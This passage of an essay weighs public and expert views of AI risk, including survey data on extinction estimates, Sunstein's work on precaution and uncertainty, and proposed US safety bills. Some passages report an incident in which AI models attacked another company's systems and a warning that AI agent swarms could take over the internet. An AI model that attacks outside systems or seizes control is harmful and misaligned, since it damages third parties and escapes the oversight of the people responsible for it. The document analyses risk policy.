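For the public, the constant is 1.4 and the weights are 0.504 for risk and 0.710 for benefit. Both formulas fit very well. The public's average overall view was −20 and the experts' was −4. If the public had kept its own risk and benefit scores but weighed them as the experts did, its average would have been:

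−7.0 − 0.483 × 34.7 + 0.795 × (−5.2) ≈ −28

That is further from the experts' view. The gap therefore comes from differences in how risky and useful the two groups think the scenarios are. Some of this is a disagreement about facts, such as how often an AI doctor would make mistakes. But values can also affect a risk score. For example, a person may call an AI judge risky because they think only a human should send someone to prison.

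Both the experts and the public saw riskier scenarios as less beneficial, with a correlation of about −0.5. The affect heuristic predicts this pattern when people judge a technology by whether they like it, and it fits the experts' ratings as well as the public's. Some of the correlation may reflect real differences between the scenarios, though, because an AI that criminals misuse is both dangerous and of little use to anyone else.

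The same gap in optimism appears in the United States. When Pew Research Center asked AI experts and the public about the next 20 years, 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The public was most hopeful about medical care, but only 44% expected a positive effect there, compared with 84% of experts.

### Who is most alarmed?

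Averages for "the public" conceal large differences. Rafe and colleagues analyzed answers from 5,255 American adults in a nationally representative Pew survey. They used latent class analysis, which looks for groups of people who give similar patterns of answers to a set of questions, in this case nine about AI's risks. They found four groups and named them:

| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
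| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

The researchers chose these names. The 29% of Americans in the "Extreme Alarm" group gave the most worried pattern of answers to the nine questions, but they do not necessarily expect a catastrophe.

People who were more concerned about AI also thought that speeding, drunk driving and other road dangers were worse problems in their communities. Dread and novelty alone don't easily explain this, because bad driving is familiar and usually kills only a few people at a time. Rafe and colleagues take it as support for the theory that people's worldviews shape their judgments of many risks. But it could also mean that some people are more anxious than others, or that some tend to choose the strongest answer on any questionnaire. The survey questions can't distinguish between these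 explanations.

Political views may relate differently to concern about AI than to concern about older hazards. The white men who rated nearly every risk as low in Slovic's survey tended to be conservative. But according to the earlier research that Rafe and colleagues review, conservatives tend to be more concerned about AI than other people, as do women, older adults and people with less formal education. If conservatives were calm about chemicals and nuclear power because they trusted industry, it is not obvious why they would distrust AI companies. Cultural cognition theorists can say that AI has acquired a different social meaning, but this explanation would be more convincing if someone had predicted the difference in advance.

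### Do catastrophe headlines crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people, which they report in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society or emphasized its benefits. They then rated their concern about various risks.

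Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias, than about catastrophe. Headlines about catastrophe increased their concern about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and a new fear must replace an old one. It is weaker evidence about politics, because a person can rate every risk as very concerning, but legislatures have limited time and agencies have limited budgets. To test whether warnings of extinction divert those resources, researchers would have to make participants choose between problems and, ideally, track what officials do.

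### Five percent or one in 15 million

The public's estimates of the probability of extinction can change enormously depending on how researchers ask for them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and skilled forecasters in a tournament on threats to humanity. The graduates' median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction from AI.

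The institute then questioned the same sample again in a different way, according to the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). This time, people first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave the chance of extinction by filling in X in "1-in-X".

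| | Percentages, no examples | "1 in X", ten examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that multiplied probability by harm would treat the first risk as one of the most urgent problems in the world and might ignore the second.

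It is tempting to conclude that the examples corrected the graduates' first answers, but the survey can't establish this. The institute changed two things at once:

| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 5% | Not tested |
| "1 in X" | Not tested | 1 in 15 million |

The examples may have shown people how small a probability can be, or the "1 in X" format may have been enough, because people usually see it used for lotteries and other long shots, while they see percentages in weather forecasts and elections. Testing percentages with examples and "1 in X" without them would separate these effects. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the new question as a hint that their first answer was too high.

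In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a follow-up in which the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the examples. Several people then chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant that extinction by AI was as unlikely as anything on the list, whatever was on it, so "1 in 30 million" should not be treated as an estimate to multiply by 8 billion.

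The original 5% may be just as unreliable. It is also the median that Coleman and colleagues found when they asked Americans about extinction in the next 100 years, and for many people it may be a conventional way of saying "unlikely". Even people who make important decisions can use percentages loosely. Karger recalls an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and suggested about 15%.

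Examples can improve an estimate when the true figure is known. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning, which is close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person, but it shows that examples do not always push people toward tiny numbers. The lightning figure helped because deaths from stings and lightning are similar enough to compare, but it cannot help anyone estimate whether a future AI system will kill people.

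The survey also doesn't show that experts' estimates would fall in the same way. In the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute guesses that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to the effect, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and the forecasters were more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but when Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the second format on either group. Even an effect a thousand times weaker would cut an expert's estimate from 3% to 0.005%.

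### A public talk at Harvard

If people hold their views about AI catastrophe so loosely, a single event might change them. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns about advanced AI, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

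Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched the answers of the 89 who completed both surveys.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Using the midpoint of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the average rose by 6 percentage points, to 57%. Most people did not change their answer, and those who knew least beforehand changed most:

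| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The event probably persuaded some of the newcomers. But the experts' decline depends on only two people, who rated their own expertise. The survey also had no comparison group that attended a different talk, and people who had just heard a speaker argue that the risk is high may have felt some pressure to agree, even anonymously.

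The starting figure is a much worse guide to public opinion than the change is. People who spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be interested in the idea already, and the matched results leave out half of those who attended. The answer options may also have raised the figure. The lowest of the seven ranges was "under 5%", so someone who believed the risk was one in a million had to choose the same answer as someone who believed it was 4%. The other six ranges were all above the median that the 912 college graduates gave for AI.

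### Estimates from experts and forecasters

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It included 89 experts, some of them in AI, and 80 "superforecasters", people chosen for their record of accurate predictions. The table compares their median estimates with the other estimates. The questions differ, so only the first four rows are directly comparable.

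| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Same | 3% |
| College graduates, percentages | Same | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | Same | 1 in 30 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similar loss of human power, no time limit | 5% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | Same, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

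In percentages, the graduates' estimate of the risk was about five times as high as the superforecasters' and slightly lower than the AI experts'. In the other format, their estimate was far lower than either group's. People could therefore use this table to argue either that the public exaggerates the danger of AI or that it underestimates it.

The experts' medians are also an uncertain standard. In the 2023 survey, which Kestin and Soares summarize, 1,321 AI researchers answered this version of the question. Their mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, so a minority must have given very high figures. The estimates are also old, because the field has changed so much since 2023. The superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction caused by AI when they assumed that AI as capable as humans, or AI that transformed the economy, would arrive by 2070. Those who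 now think this almost certain might give a higher figure than they did in 2022.

Past accuracy has not settled which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had answers by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated the progress of AI. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute plans to check after 2030 whether people who predict well five to eight years ahead have different views about long-term dangers. But accuracy over a few years may not carry over to forecasts about the next century.

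Some of the disagreement concerns timing. In a later project, the institute brought together people concerned about AI and people skeptical of the danger. It asked them about a group of very bad outcomes that included extinction and the loss of at least half the world's population. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the concerned group gave these outcomes a 40% chance over the next 1,000 years, and the skeptics gave them 30%. The skeptics evidently found the danger plausible but thought it was mostly further away.

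Experts and superforecasters also agreed more about which risks to prioritize than about how likely those risks were. When asked in the tournament how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different threats to humanity, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

### What people want done

Most Americans endorse action against AI risks when pollsters propose it without mentioning trade-offs. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Kestin and Soares found 93% agreement in their audience even before the talk.

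People can agree with that statement without giving anything up. When people had to rank problems in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, they put healthcare and poverty ahead of preventing extinction.

In a Gallup survey published in September 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. This is better evidence that people want regulation than answers to questions that mention no tradeoff, though Gallup did not specify how much slower development would be or what people would lose as a result.

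The question also combined safety with data security, so the answers don't show how many of the 80% had catastrophe in mind. Many were probably thinking of stolen data, fraud or surveillance. A law aimed only at preventing extinction might disappoint many of the people whose answers seem to support it.

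## Are public fears of AI a bias for policy to correct?

Polls show that most Americans want AI regulated, but American politicians disagree about whether the fears behind those answers are mistaken. On September 14, 2026, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Two months later, Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said that Americans are "rightly concerned" about unchecked AI as she announced a safety bill with a Republican and another Democrat (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

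Trump's administration has been more cautious than his words suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Neither politician's statement distinguishes between the harms people may fear. Someone could be wrong to fear a robot uprising but right to fear that an AI system will shut down a hospital's computers.

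### The case for correction

For many people, the easiest AI disaster to picture comes from a film. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that stories such as *The Matrix* and *Terminator* give audiences a distorted idea of what AI can do. They think the films make a machine takeover look like the work of a superhero villain, so audiences dismiss it. If availability works here as it does for plane crashes, however, people will overestimate the chance of a takeover.

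Some campaigners may have made the distortion worse. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, criticizes warnings that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He still believes the risk exists, and writes that real danger is considerably closer than it was in 2023.

The most developed argument against strict rules comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They write mainly about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they don't accuse the public of bias. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts activity because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.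 They argue that an intervention with more of these features should have a stronger justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that limits on releasing AI models could meet that standard. Governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict models that anyone can download, then restrict paid access to the rest, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved.

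Such rules would also take useful tools away from everyone else, and this loss is easy to miss. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and it criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Officials weighing the restrictions could easily imagine a criminal's secret messages but not industries that didn't exist yet, so only the danger was what Margolis calls "on screen."

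Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. They point out that for years software has been far better than people at finding certain security flaws. Anyone could download this software, and defenders used it to fix their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the fear of cyberattacks has some basis, because schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and face real risk from AI.

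Their argument works best when an outsider misuses a tool, because the developer is then only indirectly responsible. It is weaker when a company's own system does the damage, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Resilience also can't help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

### Which AI harms deserve extra weight?

The case for taking public fear seriously rests on three features from the psychometric studies: people did not choose the risk, it could be catastrophic, and experts do not understand it well.

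Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, supports the first of these claims. He argues that AI companies underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace each other and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Many people seem to share his suspicion. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a five-country survey in which 42% of respondents thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

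On the third claim, *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that experts can't list everything that might go wrong with the most advanced AI, let alone assign probabilities.

These claims are true of some AI harms and false of others:

| Harm | Imposed on its victims? | Harms many at once? | Poorly understood by experts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Usually | Possibly | Partly |
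| Job loss | Usually | Possibly, but seldom fatally | Partly |
| A chatbot's bad advice | Seldom for adults, more often for children | No | Less so, because researchers can test it |

Extinction has all three features. It would kill people who have never used AI along with those who built it. For most imposed risks, lack of consent is mainly a reason to make the responsible company pay compensation. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so any protection has to come beforehand.

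A cyberattack on a hospital also harms patients who never agreed to the risk, but the survivors can sue, and engineers can learn from each attack. In a September 2026 essay that ABC News quotes, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Past attacks are a poor guide to an event of that size.

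Job loss raises a question of fairness more than one of safety. If AI makes a country richer but puts its translators out of work, testing models for dangerous abilities before release would not help them, but the country could afford to compensate them. Money may not be enough, since people in the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe often talked about respect and being replaceable.

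The case for extra weight is weakest for a chatbot's bad advice. An adult who asks a chatbot about a rash has chosen to do so and can also ask a doctor. Researchers can measure how often chatbots and doctors give harmful answers, so officials can compare the rates. Children are an exception because they can't meaningfully consent, and parents may not know what a chatbot is telling them.

### Is it probability neglect?

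A critic who accuses people of neglecting the probability of an AI catastrophe needs a well-founded estimate that the probability is tiny. Such estimates exist for the risk of dying on a commercial flight, but the risk of extinction from AI may not be tiny, and estimates of it may not be well founded.

Even the lower expert estimates are not tiny by the standards of everyday hazards. The superforecasters' median in 2022 was a 0.38% chance by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, it comes to:

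0.0038 / 78 ≈ 49 in a million a year

That is nearly half the average American's annual risk of dying on the roads, about 108 in a million, and few people would say that drivers who wear seat belts against that risk are neglecting probability. The median estimate from AI experts in the same tournament was 3%, or about 385 in a million a year.

The college graduates' answer fell to 1 in 30 million when the question changed. A skeptic can cite that drop and say these figures are only opinions, but the lower figure has no better evidence behind it, so it isn't a reason to think frightened people are wrong.

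In a footnote to his original essay, Sunstein exempted cases like this, where people can't assign a probability, from the charge of neglect.

A narrower version of the charge could still be true. Suppose a person thinks the risk of extinction is 5%, then accepts new evidence that it is 0.05%. If she still wants exactly as much protection as before, she is probably neglecting probability, whatever the correct figure is. Researchers could test this by giving people different estimates from sources they trust. Insensitivity to probability can also produce too little concern, which may be why people in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues gave extinction a low priority.

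The philosopher Huw Price sees this as the more serious mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a government ignores any hazard with less than one expected death. It can then ignore an accident that would kill 1,000 people if the chance is below 1 in 1,000, but it can ignore an event that would kill all 8 billion people alive only if the chance is below 1 in 8 billion. Price was responding to commentators, some of them well qualified, who dismissed AI's risks without meeting this standard.

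His rule identifies the risks that deserve attention, but not how much a government should give up to reduce them.

### Planning without a reliable probability

Sunstein has returned to that problem several times since 2002. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he distinguishes risk, where analysts can assign probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Many cases fall in between, because analysts know a probability only to within a range.

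A range is sometimes enough. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in the range the benefits fall. For AI, the range is often too wide for this method. Suppose that a safety law costs the United States $10 billion a year. At $10 million per life for 340 million Americans, it pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of extinction by:

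$10 billion / (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 3 in a million

The law has to remove about 6% of the risk if the superforecasters are right, but less than 1% is enough if the AI experts are right. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 in 30 million, however, even a law that removed the risk completely would be worth only about $1.5 million a year. The calculation leaves out foreigners, future generations and every harm short of extinction, but including them would not make the probability easier to estimate.

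When such calculations fail, a regulator could use the maximin rule (also called minimax) and avoid the worst outcome. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) calls this "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He finds it attractive under four conditions, one of which is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. The publisher's summary of his 2021 book *Averting Catastrophe* adds that the rule may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

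The 2024 article makes the choice depend on how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and on what people would lose by avoiding that worst case. Sunstein imagines a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Following minimax would mean banning it, which seems foolish. If the worst case were millions of deaths and the best case only slightly better than doing without the technology, a ban would be sensible even though nobody knew the odds.

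AI is a hard case because both the best and the worst outcomes are extreme. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20% or 60%. But he thinks that eliminating the worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He ultimately accepts strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He also accepts that this may lead people to take too many precautions.

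This is very different from his warnings about panic, though he has not simply reversed his position. His other recent writing on AI is about different subjects. *Artificial Intelligence* (Sunstein, 2025) discusses "choice engines" that could help consumers make better decisions, and *Imperfect Oracle* (Sunstein, 2025) discusses the limits of what AI can predict.

Precaution carries risks of its own, as Sunstein also argues in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure for a disease or leave hospitals without the best tools to defend their computers. A society that spends heavily on every catastrophe it can imagine may have nothing left for more likely harms. Sunstein adds that scholars once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as model cases for minimax, and that both examples now look badly out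 of date.

Instead of banning AI, governments could prepare to act later. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should build the capacity to oversee AI now, while they are still deeply uncertain about what it will be able to do. This avoids most of the losses a ban would cause. It is less useful if a disaster comes quickly, or if officials build the capacity and never decide when to use it.

### Four questions about testing before release

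An official who has to respond to a public fear can ask four questions about it:

1. Is the belief behind the fear accurate? If not, the official should begin by informing people.
2. Is the estimate of the risk reliable? If not, a low official figure can't settle the matter.
3. Which feature of the hazard drives the concern? The answer shows which remedies could help.
4. Is that feature a moral reason for more protection, or for some other response, such as compensation?

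The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs and her colleagues are drafting, is a good test case. Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of three serious proposals in Congress. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent organizations.

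The belief that advanced models can attack outside systems is accurate, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. The belief that they could cause human extinction is a forecast that nobody can check against a record. The attack is still a warning, as the Three Mile Island accident was, but an honest official would describe the two beliefs differently and not use the first as proof of the second.

Neither risk has a reliable estimate. This favors testing in particular, because a test can give officials information they lack. A model that fails to break into a well-defended network in a careful trial is probably less dangerous than one that succeeds. But evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. If *Dark Speculation* is right that nobody can list every danger, a model that passes may still be unsafe.

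People worry about AI for different reasons. Testing would help someone who fears that a company's model will harm strangers, or that experts don't understand what they are building, but it would do little for someone worried about losing a job. A legislator who cites general anxiety about AI as support for this bill is therefore counting some people it wouldn't help.

Imposed risk and scientific ignorance are both moral reasons to act, but they support different parts of the bill. Outsiders never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to make developers pay for the harm. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would directly address Kolt's complaint. Scientific ignorance is a reason to test the models. Dread alone would justify only cheap measures to relieve it.

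These answers support mandatory testing more strongly than they support the power to block a release. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. The SAFE AI Act goes much further. A blocked model can't benefit anyone, so the official who blocks it should have to show what the tests found and why a lesser measure, such as a limited release, wouldn't be enough. The bill would at least go through Congress, which avoids one feature Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

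Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. For much of that time, the government could stop a model but would lack the tests that should inform its decision.

### Vivid warnings and reassurance

Talk of extinction does not seem to move people, which is a practical problem for campaigners who think the danger is real. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method prevents people from rating every message highly.

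Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. The results only rank the messages against each other, so they don't show that the messages about existential risk had no effect, or that people who liked the messages about jobs would act on them. In focus groups, people rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

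Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about harms close to home, and they openly propose using the availability heuristic. They discuss the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, after conversations with a chatbot, and acknowledge that such a story can lead people to overestimate how common these deaths are. They still consider vivid stories of present harms relevant to raising AI's importance as a public issue, "regardless of how common they may be".

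There is a respectable argument that availability can be the solution instead of the problem. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, written for The New Republic after Hurricane Sandy, Sunstein observes that people who ignore serious dangers are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of past disasters. He also warns that overreacting can do as much harm as ignoring a danger.

The hurricane is an easier case than AI. Forecasters know roughly where a storm will land, so a frightening picture moves people toward a response that the evidence supports. A campaigner who makes a rare harm seem common moves people away from the evidence. Nobody knows whether frightening people about extinction from AI makes their view of the risk more or less accurate. Adding the true frequency of a harm to a tragic story would make the story more honest, but if vivid outcomes make people less sensitive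 to probability, the number may not undo the story's effect.

A second problem is that the law may not address the harm in the story used to win support for it. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for measures that reduce AI's risks more broadly, including catastrophic ones. A mother who signs a petition after reading about a teenager's death presumably thinks it will make chatbots safer for teenagers. If the resulting law only requires tests of whether models can help build weapons, the campaign has used her grief for a purpose she didn't choose. The campaign could avoid this by telling her what the law would do, or by supporting a law that also protects children.

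Vivid scenarios can be useful without exploiting fear. *Dark Speculation* proposes that experts write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, then separately estimate the losses and probabilities. The stories help them notice dangers, and the estimates help them judge how worried to be. The probabilities would still be rough, for the reasons the paper gives.

Politicians and companies should meet the same standard. Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, described recent incidents as "science fiction come to life" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Amodei recommends sober, factual discussion that admits uncertainty. His own warning about the internet included a time frame and a damage estimate, which others can check later, but in the passage ABC News quoted, he did not say how likely the damage was.

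Companies also have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the risks of AI overblown, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. His question weakens his claim of a hoax, because people are usually more believable when they speak against their own interests. But a company can sound worried in public and still resist strict rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

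Reassurance can mislead as easily as alarm can. A company that says its model is safe should say which dangers it tested for, what it found and what it didn't test. Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests, since a frightened public has little reason to accept the word of a company that profits from releasing the model.
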